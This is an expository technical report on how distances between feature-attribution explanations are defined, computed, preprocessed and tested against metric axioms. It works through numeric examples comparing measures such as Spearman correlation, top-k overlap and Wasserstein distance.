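# What a distance between two feature-attribution explanations must satisfy, and how candidate distances are tested

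## Attributions, and why anyone measures the distance between two of them

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input with many features, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table row, and returns an output, such as a score for the class "panda". An attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to that output. Researchers use attributions to debug models and to compare them. Comparing models this way requires a distance, which is a function that takes two attributions and returns a non-negative number, larger when the two differ more. Many functions fit that description, but they do not all rank pairs of attributions in the same order, so a conclusion about two models can depend on which distance the researcher picked.

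Let f be the model and x an input with d features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define a feature attribution method as any mapping Φ that takes a model and an input and returns d real numbers. The mapping Φ is the explainer, and the vector φ = Φ(f, x) is the attribution, or explanation. This definition is so broad that even a function returning random numbers satisfies it, and Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) used one as a control in *How Good is your Explanation?*

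Each row of the COMPAS dataset describes a criminal defendant by seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of jail stay, degree of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. An attribution for a prediction of "high risk" might give +0.31 to prior crimes, −0.12 to age, +0.08 to length of stay and roughly zero to the other four (the figures are invented). For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the attribution is a grid of 50,176 scores, which software usually displays as a heat map. If the class is "panda", the high scores might lie on the black fur around the eyes.

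Six explainers recur in the literature on distances.

| Explainer | How a feature's score arises | Sign of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | The derivative of the class score with respect to that feature, at the input itself | Either, or absolute values only, as in Fel and colleagues |
| Integrated Gradients | The average of that derivative along a straight line from a baseline input (often all zeros) to x, times the feature's change along the line | Either |
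| Grad-CAM | A sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, each weighted by the average gradient of the class score, enlarged to the size of the image | Never negative, since the formula replaces negative sums by zero |
| RISE | An average of many random masks, each weighted by the class score of the masked image | Never negative if the class score is a probability |
| LIME | The feature's coefficient in a simple linear model fitted to the outputs for perturbed copies of x | Either |
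| SHAP | The Shapley value: the average change in output when the feature joins those already present, over all orders of joining | Either |

Scores from different methods do not share a unit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of explainers, gives the example of the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The gradient is about 0.034, while Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives about 0.993. Both values are correct, but the gradient measures the slope at x = 1, where the curve is almost flat, and Integrated Gradients measures the function's total rise from the baseline.

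### Three comparisons that call for a distance

Studies of stability keep the model and the explainer fixed and change the input slightly. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, collect the data points z that lie within a radius r of x and receive the same prediction. They define the max sensitivity of an explainer at x as

max over z of D(Φ(f, x), Φ(f, z)),

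where D is a distance between attributions. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum by a weighted average over the same neighbourhood. Low values are desirable in both cases. The definitions leave D open, but the choice has consequences. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a weighted mix of two explainers has an average sensitivity no higher than the weighted average of the two. They prove it for the Euclidean distance, with the help of the triangle inequality, and the proof gives no such guarantee for a distance that violates that inequality.

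Studies of disagreement keep the model and the input fixed and change the explainer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work, and 21 of them had often seen explainers disagree about the same prediction. How the interviewees judged disagreement can inform the choice of a distance. All but one thought that the raw importance values of two explainers are not directly comparable, since LIME returns coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns shares of the model's output. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

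Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement and found that it varied widely. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that uses regression) had a rank correlation of about 0.90 over superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels. A rank correlation of 1 means that two explanations order the features identically. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the granularity of the features matters, but these two figures don't show how much, because the explainers also differ.

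Some disagreement of this kind carries no information about the model. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) returns (½, ½). With baseline (1, 0), only the second feature changes along the path, so the result is (0, 1). Any reasonable distance between these attributions is positive, although the model, the input and even the explainer's name are the same.

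Sarpong and Commey conclude from such cases that, in general, a disagreement between two explainers is informative about the model only to the extent that the explainers share four choices: the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the value function (the rule for what the model outputs when some features count as absent) and the perturbation distribution (the scheme for masking or altering the input). They therefore recommend that researchers first confirm that both explainers address the same output over the same features, then compare value functions and baselines, then estimate the approximation error of each explainer, and only then report a substantive disagreement. By this standard, a gap between a plain gradient and KernelSHAP is expected because the two compute different quantities, but a practitioner who has to act on one of them must still choose which to use.

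Model comparison keeps the input and the explainer and changes the model. Here the choice of distance matters most, because researchers read the resulting number as a fact about the models themselves: do two networks of similar accuracy reach their answers on similar grounds? Fel and colleagues split a dataset into five parts and train five networks, each on all parts but one. For an image x from part i they compute

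d(φₓ⁽ⁱ⁾, φₓ⁽ʲ⁾),

the distance between the attribution from network i, which never saw x in training, and the attribution from network j, which did. If both networks classify x correctly, a small distance is desirable, since the grounds for the decision then survive the removal of x from the training data. If only one of them is right, a large distance is desirable, because the same explanation should not support two contradictory answers. Two summary scores, MeGe and ReCo, condense these distances.

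The idea comes from the theory of algorithmic stability, which studies how much the result of training changes when a training example is removed. Fel and colleagues warn that this differs from the stability of an explanation under small changes to the input. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Thomas Fel presents the approach as a way to identify models whose explanations are better.

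Sarpong and Commey state their principle for pairs of explainers, but it seems to apply equally to pairs of models. Suppose one network takes pixel values between 0 and 1 and another takes values shifted to have a mean of zero. An all-zero baseline is then a black image for the first network and an average grey one for the second, so Integrated Gradients compares the input with a different reference image for each. Grad-CAM raises a similar problem because the resolution of its map depends on the last convolutional layer, which may differ between architectures. Fel and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distances only between networks that share an architecture. RISE adds sampling error. Two runs on the same network use different random masks and will usually produce maps some distance apart, so a distance between two networks means little unless it clearly exceeds the distance between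 such runs.

### Why the input has to stay the same

Fel and colleagues compare attributions only for the same input, where the object cannot have moved. They considered measuring distances between attributions of different images of a class, to test whether the model uses the same evidence across them, but rejected this because objects in photographs vary in position, size and orientation. Attributions that cover the same pixels can therefore reflect different visual features, such as a panda's ear in one photograph and a patch of bamboo in another. The distance can also be large when both attributions mark the same feature, because the panda sits on the left in one picture and on the right in the other.

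The remedy solves the second problem but only part of the first. Two networks given the same photograph may both assign high scores to the pixels around the eyes, one because of the colour of the fur and the other because of the outline. The distance between their attributions would still be small. Fel's thesis similarly argues for moving beyond where a model looks to what it sees there. A small distance on the same input is therefore good evidence that two models use the same region, but weaker evidence that they use the same property of it.

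The argument is weaker for tables. The column for prior crimes means the same thing in every row, so a score can at least refer to the same feature across inputs. Stability studies also compare different inputs, but only within a small radius of each other, which limits how far an object can shift.

### Sanity checks on explainers, on distances and on scores

The literature uses the phrase "sanity check" for tests of quite different objects.

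Julius Adebayo and colleagues made the phrase popular in 2018 with two checks on explainers, which Sarpong and Commey describe. One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. The attribution should change substantially in either case, because an explanation of a model should depend on what the model has learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed the first check because its maps looked much the same after the weights were randomized.

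Researchers test a distance without a model, by constructing artificial attributions whose correct ordering is known in advance and checking whether the distance reproduces that ordering. Fel and colleagues used two such tests to screen their candidate distances, one with a spot of importance that moves gradually across an image and one with noise of increasing strength.

Fel and colleagues also checked the scores they had built from distances, MeGe and ReCo, by deliberately damaging networks. They added noise to the weights of 5, 10 and 30 per cent of the layers, or trained with the same percentages of wrong labels. Both scores should fall as the damage grows, and they did for all the explainers tested, over 175 networks in total. Fel and colleagues call this a necessary but not a sufficient condition.

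Passing one of these checks does not imply passing the others. The check on scores tests the explainer, the distance and the summary formula together, so if a score fails to fall, the check does not show which of them is at fault. A score could fall even with a mediocre distance if the networks are damaged severely enough. The check on explainers also assumes an answer to the question that the check on distances addresses, because saying that an attribution "changed substantially" after the weights were randomized requires comparing two attributions, by eye or with a distance.

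### Axioms for explainers are not requirements on distances

Much of the theory of attribution consists of axioms, and it is easy to assume that they also settle how to compare attributions. They concern a different object. Completeness, for instance, demands that the scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline x′:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

Sensitivity, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the term, requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. Bhatt and colleagues use the same word for instability, which is undesirable. Both axioms constrain Φ and can't be stated without mentioning the model. A requirement on a distance, such as symmetry, constrains d(φ, ψ) for any two vectors φ and ψ, regardless of where they came from. A distance that meets every formal requirement can therefore still be applied to random scores,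 and an unsuitable distance can compare attributions badly even when the explainer that produced them satisfies every axiom.

The axioms do affect the differences a distance has to measure. Suppose two models have two features each, and Integrated Gradients returns (6, 2) for one and (1.5, 0.5) for the other. Completeness requires each model's attributions to sum to the rise in its output above the baseline value, which is 8 for the first model and 2 for the second. The Euclidean distance between the vectors is about 4.7, but a distance that ignores overall scale gives zero because the proportions are identical. No axiom for explainers determines which answer is right. That depends on whether the researcher counts a difference in the size of the output as a difference in explanation.

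Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive, and their result has a consequence for distances. They consider twice continuously differentiable models on inputs between 0 and 1, and explainers that satisfy completeness, sensitivity and linearity (the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions). Every such explainer returns the gradient times (x − x′), feature by feature, plus a remainder. If the explainer also responds to changes in the model at a rate of at most L, the remainder has Euclidean length at most L·d·M/2, where M is the largest curvature of the model. It follows from the triangle inequality that two such explainers with the same baseline and with rates L₁ and L₂ satisfy

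‖Φ₁(f, x) − Φ₂(f, x)‖ ≤ (L₁ + L₂)·d·M/2.

On a nearly linear model, the two attributions must therefore be close, and their agreement reflects the shared axioms at least as much as it confirms either explanation. However, the bound is for the Euclidean distance. A distance that compares only the ranks of the features can still be large, because a very small shift is enough to reorder features whose scores nearly tie.

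## The distances in use and how each is computed

Besides distances that compare scores and distances that compare ranks, there are some that depend only on the highest-scored features, and some that also depend on where in the image the scores lie. A small example makes the differences concrete. Take four features in a row, such as four neighbouring pixels, and three attributions:

A = (6, 3, 1, 0)

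B = (3, 6, 1, 0)

C = (0, 1, 3, 6)

B swaps A's two highest scores, which belong to adjacent features. C reverses A, so most of its importance is at the other end of the row. B is closer to A by almost any intuitive standard. The table gives the distance from A to each (author's arithmetic on invented scores). Several of the measures are similarities that equal 1 for identical attributions. For a similarity s, the usual distance is 1 − s.

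| Distance | What it depends on | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Scores, feature by feature | 6 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | The same, with more weight on large gaps | 4.24 | 8.94 |
| 1 − cosine | Proportions among the scores | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 1 − Pearson correlation | Scores relative to their mean | 0.43 | 1.90 |
| 1 − Spearman correlation | Ranks | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 − absolute value of the Spearman correlation | Ranks, in either direction | 0.2 | 0 |
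| 1 − Kendall correlation | Order within each pair of features | 0.33 | 2 |
| 1 − top-2 overlap | Membership of the top two | 0 | 1 |
| 1 − rank-biased overlap (p = 0.5) | Membership of the top group at every depth | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 1 − SSIM | Means, variances and covariance | 0.43 | 1.90 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Shares of the total importance | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Chi-square distance | Shares of the total importance | 0.2 | 1.4 |
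| 1-Wasserstein | Shares, and the positions of the features | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Only one row puts C closer to A than B, and it is the distance that Fel and colleagues adopted.

### Comparing the scores directly

Write φ and ψ for two attributions over the same d features. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute differences. The ℓ2 distance, which is the Euclidean one, squares them first:

ℓ1 = Σ |φᵢ − ψᵢ|

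ℓ2 = √( Σ (φᵢ − ψᵢ)² )

The differences between A and B are 3, −3, 0 and 0, so the ℓ1 distance is 6 and the ℓ2 distance is √18. A pixel that differs by 10 adds as much to ℓ1 as ten pixels that differ by 1, but it adds as much to the sum of squares in ℓ2 as a hundred such pixels. Mean squared error, another common choice, is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by d.

Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, objects that extreme values can distort these norms and that pixels with hardly any importance count as much as the important ones. In one experiment, Tan trained a neural network to predict LIME's explanation for a handwritten digit from the image alone. When LIME used only ten perturbed samples per digit, its explanations were so erratic that the predicted ones had a Spearman correlation of about 0.02 with them. Yet the ℓ1 error was 0.165, which Tan describes as low. An ℓ1 value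 is hard to interpret on its own because no fixed level indicates that two attributions are unrelated.

The cosine measures the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(φ, ψ) = Σ φᵢψᵢ / (‖φ‖·‖ψ‖)

The cosine of A and B is 37/46, or 0.80. The Pearson correlation is the cosine computed after subtracting each attribution's mean from its scores. This subtraction matters for heat maps without negative scores, because their cosine cannot fall below zero even if one map is high exactly where the other is low. A and C have a cosine of +0.13 but a Pearson correlation of −0.90.

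### Comparing the ranks

The Spearman correlation ρ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no scores tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)² / (d(d² − 1)),

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the ranks of feature i in the two attributions. The ranks are (1, 2, 3, 4) for A, (2, 1, 3, 4) for B and (4, 3, 2, 1) for C. The squared differences from A add up to 2 for B and to 20 for C, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 in the first case and 1 − 120/60 = −1 in the second.

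Kendall's τ is the number of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. A and B agree on five of the six pairs, which gives τ = 4/6, while A and C agree on none.

A correlation can be negative, and researchers have treated negative values in at least three ways. The plain distance 1 − ρ puts C at the maximum distance of 2 from A. Fel and colleagues use 1 − |ρ|, which is 0.2 for B and 0 for C. It therefore treats A and its reversal as identical and cannot be a metric. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), a study of attributions over words, replaces negative correlations with zero, on the ground that they can spuriously lower an average. This puts C at distance 1 from A, the same as an unrelated ranking, so the distance no longer separates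 reversed rankings from unrelated ones, but it never treats a ranking and its reversal as identical.

The practical harm of taking the absolute value is uncertain. Two networks with the same architecture and mostly the same training data will seldom produce reversed maps of the same photograph. But Grad-CAM maps are smooth and contain few independent values, so moderately negative correlations can arise by chance, and each of them counts as partial agreement under 1 − |ρ|.

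### Comparing the top features

Many users care only about the few features with the highest scores. If T(φ) is the set of the k highest-scored features, then

top-k overlap = |T(φ) ∩ T(ψ)| / k.

The result depends heavily on k. With k = 2, A shares both of its top features with B and neither with C. With k = 1, A shares its top feature with neither, so B and C are equally far from A. With k = 3, the overlap with C rises to 2/3. The overlap expected by chance also depends on k. Tan compares the top 25 per cent of pixels, where two unrelated maps overlap by about 0.25, and reports an overlap of 0.26 for LIME with ten samples and 0.64 with a hundred. *Perturbing Inputs* compares the top half of the words in a sentence, where the overlap expected by chance is about 0.5.

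The Dice and Jaccard coefficients extend the idea to sets S and T of different sizes, for instance all pixels above some threshold:

Dice = 2|S ∩ T| / (|S| + |T|)

Jaccard = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Image researchers call the Jaccard coefficient intersection over union. For two sets of size k, the Dice coefficient equals the top-k overlap. Jaccard equals Dice / (2 − Dice), so the two coefficients rank any collection of pairs in the same order and differ only in their values.

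Krishna and colleagues turned the practitioners' remarks about top features, order and signs into six measures. Four of them are fractions of k, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) sets out. Each counts the features that meet a condition:

| Measure | Condition for a feature to count | A and B, k = 3 | A and C, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In the top k of both | 1 | 2/3 |
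| Rank agreement | In both, at the same rank | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | In both, with the same sign | 1 | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both, with the same rank and sign | 1/3 | 0 |

Feature agreement is the same as top-k overlap. Rank agreement is much stricter, perhaps too strict for some purposes. If the last feature of A rises to a score of 9, every other feature moves down one place, and rank agreement with the original A drops to zero at any k, even though the other three features keep their order. The remaining two measures are the Spearman correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. This share is 5/6 for A and B and 0 for A and C. Without ties it equals (1 + τ)/2, which is Kendall's τ rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

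Rank-biased overlap, which comes from the comparison of search-engine results, avoids a single choice of k. It averages the overlap Oⱼ of the top j features over every depth j, with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

RBO = (O₁ + p·O₂ + p²·O₃ + …) / (1 + p + p² + …)

For A and B, the overlaps at depths 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 1 and 1. For A and C, they are 0, 0, 2/3 and 1. With p = 0.5, the scores are 0.47 for A and B and 0.16 for A and C. With p = 0.9, which gives deeper ranks more weight, they rise to 0.71 and 0.37. The researcher must now choose p instead of k, but the score changes gradually with p.

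### Comparing maps as images and as distributions

SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from research on image quality. It combines the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ_φψ of two maps:

SSIM = (2μ_φμ_ψ + c₁)(2σ_φψ + c₂) / ((μ_φ² + μ_ψ² + c₁)(σ_φ² + σ_ψ² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominator away from zero. For images, software normally evaluates the formula in a small window that slides across both maps, then averages the results. The four features in the example fit into one window. A, B and C all have the same mean and variance, so SSIM equals the Pearson correlation when the constants are negligible. The two measures differ when the overall level changes. For example, doubling every score in A leaves its Pearson correlation with the original at 1 but lowers SSIM to 0.64.

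The 1-Wasserstein distance treats importance as a quantity to transport. It first divides each map by its sum, so that the scores become shares P and Q of a total of 1. It is then the cost of the cheapest plan that turns P into Q:

W₁(P, Q) = min Σ πᵢⱼ·cᵢⱼ,

where πᵢⱼ is the share moved from feature i to feature j and cᵢⱼ is the distance between their positions. A becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and B becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0), so the cheapest plan moves 0.3 by one place. For features in a row there is a shortcut, which is to add up the absolute differences between the running totals. The running totals are 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1 for A and 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for C. The differences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 2.0, which means that importance travels two places on average. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels the table of costs cᵢⱼ has about 2.5 billion entries, and Fel and colleagues list the computing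 time as a drawback.

Divergences also compare shares, but without reference to positions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), is 0.3 from A to B and infinite from A to C, because C gives no importance at all to the first feature. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing both maps with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

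It runs from 0 to 1. The chi-square distance, Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)²/(Pᵢ + Qᵢ), runs from 0 to 2.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, use both measures, together with the Pearson correlation, to compare attribution maps with maps of where people looked. On chest X-rays, one of their models came close to the maximum similarity on the Jensen–Shannon and chi-square measures, but its Pearson correlation was close to zero. They explain that two maps can cover the same region with unrelated intensities. Two nearly flat maps can also produce this combination. For example, the maps (2.6, 2.4, 2.6, 2.4) and (2.6, 2.6, 2.4, 2.4) have a Jensen–Shannon similarity above 0.999 and a Pearson correlation of exactly 0. A low divergence between two diffuse maps is therefore weak evidence that they agree on which features matter.

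### Which measures researchers use, and where the habit of ranks came from

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and lists the similarity measures found in them. For feature attributions, it cites 19 works for a broad group that contains norms, mean squared error, cosine and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and 14 for classification scores such as accuracy or F1 (which equals Dice) after thresholding. It cites 12 for Spearman or Kendall correlation, 6 for top-k overlap, 5 each for intersection over union and SSIM, and 2 for the Wasserstein distance, which it calls earth mover's distance. These counts are only a rough guide to popularity, because the review leaves out publications that merely apply an existing evaluation method.

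The practice of reporting rank correlation and top-k overlap goes back largely to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at a conference in 2019), by Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou. They altered images imperceptibly, changing the attribution but not the model's prediction. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe three versions of the attack. One lowers the total importance of the features that originally ranked highest, another raises the importance of a region the attacker has picked, and the third shifts the attribution's centre of mass. They cite the 2017 paper as using both Spearman correlation and top-k overlap.

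Others adopted the first of these, the Spearman correlation, within a year. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) uses it, crediting Ghorbani and colleagues, and argues that an explanation is useful mainly for how it ranks the parts of the input. Fel and colleagues give nearly the same reason and cite the same line of work.

The argument is stronger for tables than for images. A loan officer can read off the three most important columns of an application, but nobody reads the ranks of 50,176 pixels. People viewing an image see regions, whereas the Spearman correlation ignores where pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way doesn't change it. Ghorbani and colleagues also used it for a different purpose, to show that an attribution had changed, and a measure that suits this isn't necessarily the best for judging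 whether two models agree.

Fel and colleagues call the comparison of explanations an open problem. They screened distances built from six candidates: the 1-Wasserstein distance, the Dice coefficient, the Spearman rank correlation ρ, SSIM, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. They did not include cosine, Kendall's τ or the divergences. All six candidates passed both tests, so Fel and colleagues chose 1 − |ρ| for other reasons, including consistency with earlier work.

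### How preprocessing changes the distance

Researchers usually alter attributions before applying any of these formulas, and the alteration can matter more than the formula. Stefani and colleagues, who are unusually explicit about this step, resize the map to the input's resolution, replace negative scores with zero, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and then divide by the sum. They write that this conversion "determines which properties of the explanation survive the comparison".

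A distance may ignore the signs of the scores. Let D = (6, −3, 1, 0), which is A with the sign of its second score reversed, so the second feature is now evidence against the prediction.

| Treatment of A and D | ℓ1 distance | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | 6 | 0.40 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 3 | 0.63 |
| Absolute scores | 0 | 1 |

The sign also affects which features rank highest. The top two features of D are the first and second when ranked by magnitude, as in A, but the first and third when ranked by signed value.

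The Wasserstein distance and the divergences require non-negative maps, so they cannot be applied directly to signed attributions. Stefani and colleagues discard negative scores because human gaze has no counterpart to them. That reason does not apply when comparing two models, since both can have evidence against a class. Comparing the positive and negative parts separately would keep this information but produce two distances instead of one.

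Whether a distance takes evidence against the class into account may depend on the explainer. In the experiments of Fel and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad keep the signs of their scores, so the distance includes this evidence, but saliency maps and Grad-CAM contain no negative scores.

The absolute value of a correlation differs from the correlation of absolute scores, although the two are easy to confuse in descriptions of methods. A and C contain no negative scores, so their correlation remains −1 with absolute scores, while taking the absolute value of the correlation gives +1. For A and D, taking the absolute value leaves the correlation at 0.40, while using absolute scores raises it to 1. Absolute scores discard the direction of each feature's effect, whereas the absolute correlation discards the difference between a ranking and its reverse.

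Taking absolute values of the scores can inflate the Spearman correlation between two maps. Integrated Gradients had appeared almost insensitive to the randomization of a network's weights, with correlations near 1 between the maps before and after. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to this result, pointed to pixels that score zero in both maps. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel exactly zero, whatever the network. When the other scores are absolute values, these pixels share the lowest rank in both maps, which raises the correlation. The reply showed that two random positive vectors of 784 scores, the size of a small digit image, have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zeros in the same places.

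The size of the effect follows from the formula for ranks. If a share z of the features is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are independent and positive, the expected correlation in a large map is about

ρ ≈ 3z / (1 + z + z²),

which is 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8 (author's arithmetic). With signed scores that are positive as often as negative, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and the expected correlation is zero. The reply's remedy was to correlate only the pixels that differ from the baseline. On that measure the correlation with the randomized network levelled off at about 0.4. Fel and colleagues suspect a related effect in their own results. Multiplication by the input can erase the scores over part of an image, which shortens the distance between two networks and gives Integrated Gradients a better MeGe score than it has earned.

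Normalization can also distort a comparison. Subhash and colleagues normalize every explanation to sum to 1 before they apply any similarity measure. For signed attributions the sum may be close to zero, which inflates all the scores, or negative, which reverses their signs, so (1, −3, 0, 0) becomes (−0.5, 1.5, 0, 0). Under completeness the sum is f(x) − f(x′), so the signs reverse whenever the output at x is lower than at the baseline x′. Normalization causes a different problem for SSIM, whose customary constants, 0.0001 and 0.0009, suit images with values between 0 and 1. A map of 50,176 pixels that sums to 1 has an average score of about 0.00002, so the constants dominate the formula and nearly any two diffuse maps come out as almost identical.

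Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 subtracts the lowest score, which can greatly enlarge a distance. If every score in A and B were 10 higher, as might happen with an explainer such as RISE that gives every pixel a substantial score, the ℓ1 distance between their shares would be 0.12. Subtracting the minimum first would bring it back to 0.6. Rescaling also lets one extreme pixel push all the others towards zero. Dembinsky and colleagues mention dividing by the square root of the average squared score as an alternative that is less sensitive to outliers.

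Resizing can remove the difference between two maps. If a researcher halves the resolution of the example by averaging neighbouring features, A and B both become (4.5, 0.5), and every distance between them is zero. Enlarging a map adds pixels without adding information. Stefani and colleagues enlarge their Grad-CAM maps from 14 by 14 to 448 by 448, which turns 196 values into 200,704.

The order of the steps also affects the distance. Halving the resolution of D and then removing negative scores gives (1.5, 0.5), whereas removing them first gives (3, 0.5). Once the scores are divided by their sum, the ℓ1 distance from A at the same resolution is 0.30 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

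## Formal requirements: metric axioms and invariances

A formula can return a number for any two heat maps and still behave quite unlike a distance in the everyday sense. Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a function d that has four properties for all objects φ, ψ and χ:

1. d(φ, ψ) ≥ 0.
2. d(φ, ψ) = 0 exactly when φ = ψ (identity).
3. d(φ, ψ) = d(ψ, φ) (symmetry).
4. d(φ, χ) ≤ d(φ, ψ) + d(ψ, χ) (triangle inequality).

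*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) paraphrases the triangle inequality as meaning that detours take longer.

Most candidate distances fail the identity axiom on raw attributions because they discard information. For example, (6, 3, 1, 0) and (60, 3, 1, 0) have the same ranking, so every rank distance between them is zero. A rank distance is therefore at best a pseudometric on attributions, although it may be a metric on rankings.

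Symmetry fails less often. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.74 bits from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) but 0.53 bits in the other direction. Adapting a formula to lists with different features can also break symmetry. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) replace words in a text and compare LIME's explanations before and after, so some words occur in only one of the two lists. They use Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each feature moves, and suggest a penalty of half the list's length for a missing feature. The sum covers only the features of the original explanation. The footrule is 0 from the list (a, b) to the list (a, b, c, d), but 4 in the other direction (this report's calculation). Burger and colleagues acknowledge the possible asymmetry and always measure from the original explanation.

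The triangle inequality eliminates more candidates than symmetry does. The table assumes rankings without ties.

| Distance | Attributions at distance zero | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ℓ2 | Identical ones | Holds |
| Mean squared error | Identical ones | Fails |
| 1 − SSIM | Identical ones | Fails |
| 1 − cosine | Equal up to a positive factor | Fails |
| 1 − Pearson | Equal up to a positive factor and an added constant | Fails |
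| 1 − Spearman | Same ranking | Fails |
| 1 − absolute Spearman | Same or reversed ranking | Fails |
| 1 − Kendall | Same ranking | Holds |
| 1 − absolute Kendall | Same or reversed ranking | Holds |
| 1 − rank-biased overlap | Same ranking | Holds |
| 1 − top-k overlap | Same top k | Holds |
| 1 − Jaccard | Same selected set | Holds |
| 1 − Dice | Same selected set | Fails if set sizes differ |
| Jensen–Shannon, chi-square | Same shares | Fails |
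| 1-Wasserstein | Same shares | Holds |

The distance that Fel and colleagues chose, 1 − |ρ|, violates the triangle inequality, as three rankings of four features show. Let x = (1, 2, 3, 4), y = (1, 3, 2, 4) and z = (2, 4, 1, 3). The squared rank differences add up to 2 for x and y, 4 for y and z, and 10 for x and z. The Spearman correlations are therefore 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and the distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1 (author's arithmetic). The first two distances add up to 0.6, which is less than the third. None of the correlations is negative, so 1 − ρ fails on the same rankings. Replacing Spearman's correlation with Kendall's gives distances of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which just satisfy the inequality.

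The distance based on the Dice coefficient violates the triangle inequality on the sets {1}, {1, 2} and {2}. Each single-element set is at distance 1/3 from the pair, but the two single-element sets are at distance 1 from each other. This can happen because the denominator changes from pair to pair. Top-k overlap satisfies the inequality because all its sets have the same size. The distance between two such sets S and T is the number of features in S but not in T, divided by k. For a third set U, any feature in S but not in U is either missing from T, and so counted between S and T, or present in T, and so counted between T and U. The distance from S to U therefore can't exceed the sum of the other two. Rank-biased overlap averages these distances over all depths with fixed weights, so it satisfies the inequality too.

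### Why correlations fail, and how a square root repairs them

Pearson and Spearman correlations are both cosines of an angle θ, so one minus either correlation is 1 − cos θ, which is about θ²/2 for small angles. Doubling a small angle therefore roughly quadruples the distance. Two equal small steps in the same direction add up to only about half the distance of one step that covers both, which violates the triangle inequality. Van Dongen and Enright prove that the inequality fails for any function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upwards in this way.

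The Pearson distance, defined as one minus the correlation, can violate the triangle inequality by a large margin. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (Solo, 2019) constructs three random variables with pairwise correlations cos θ, cos θ and cos⁴ θ. At θ = 45°, the two shorter distances add up to 0.59, which is less than the third distance, 0.75.

Several transformations restore the triangle inequality. The angle arccos ρ and √((1 − ρ)/2) are both metrics on suitably normalized vectors, and both put reversed attributions at the maximum distance. Researchers who want to treat an attribution and its reverse as equal can use √(1 − ρ²), given by Solo and by van Dongen and Enright, or √(1 − |ρ|), proposed by Chen, Ng and colleagues (2023) in *On triangle inequalities of correlation-based distances for gene expression profiles*.

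The proof by Chen and colleagues is short. Centre each vector and rescale it to length 1. Then

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2ρ and ‖x + y‖² = 2 + 2ρ,

so √(2 − 2|ρ|) is the distance from x to either y or −y, whichever is nearer. On a path from x to z through y, one can reverse the signs of y and z so that every step goes to the nearer version. The ordinary triangle inequality then bounds the distance from x to z or to −z, and the smaller of these two can only be shorter. In the example, the distances 0.2, 0.4 and 1 become 0.45, 0.63 and 1, and the detour is now 1.08.

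Taking the square root of 1 − |ρ| does not change which of two pairs of explanations is closer. A screening test that checks only the order of the distances therefore gives the same result for both versions, and passing it is no evidence that a distance is a metric.

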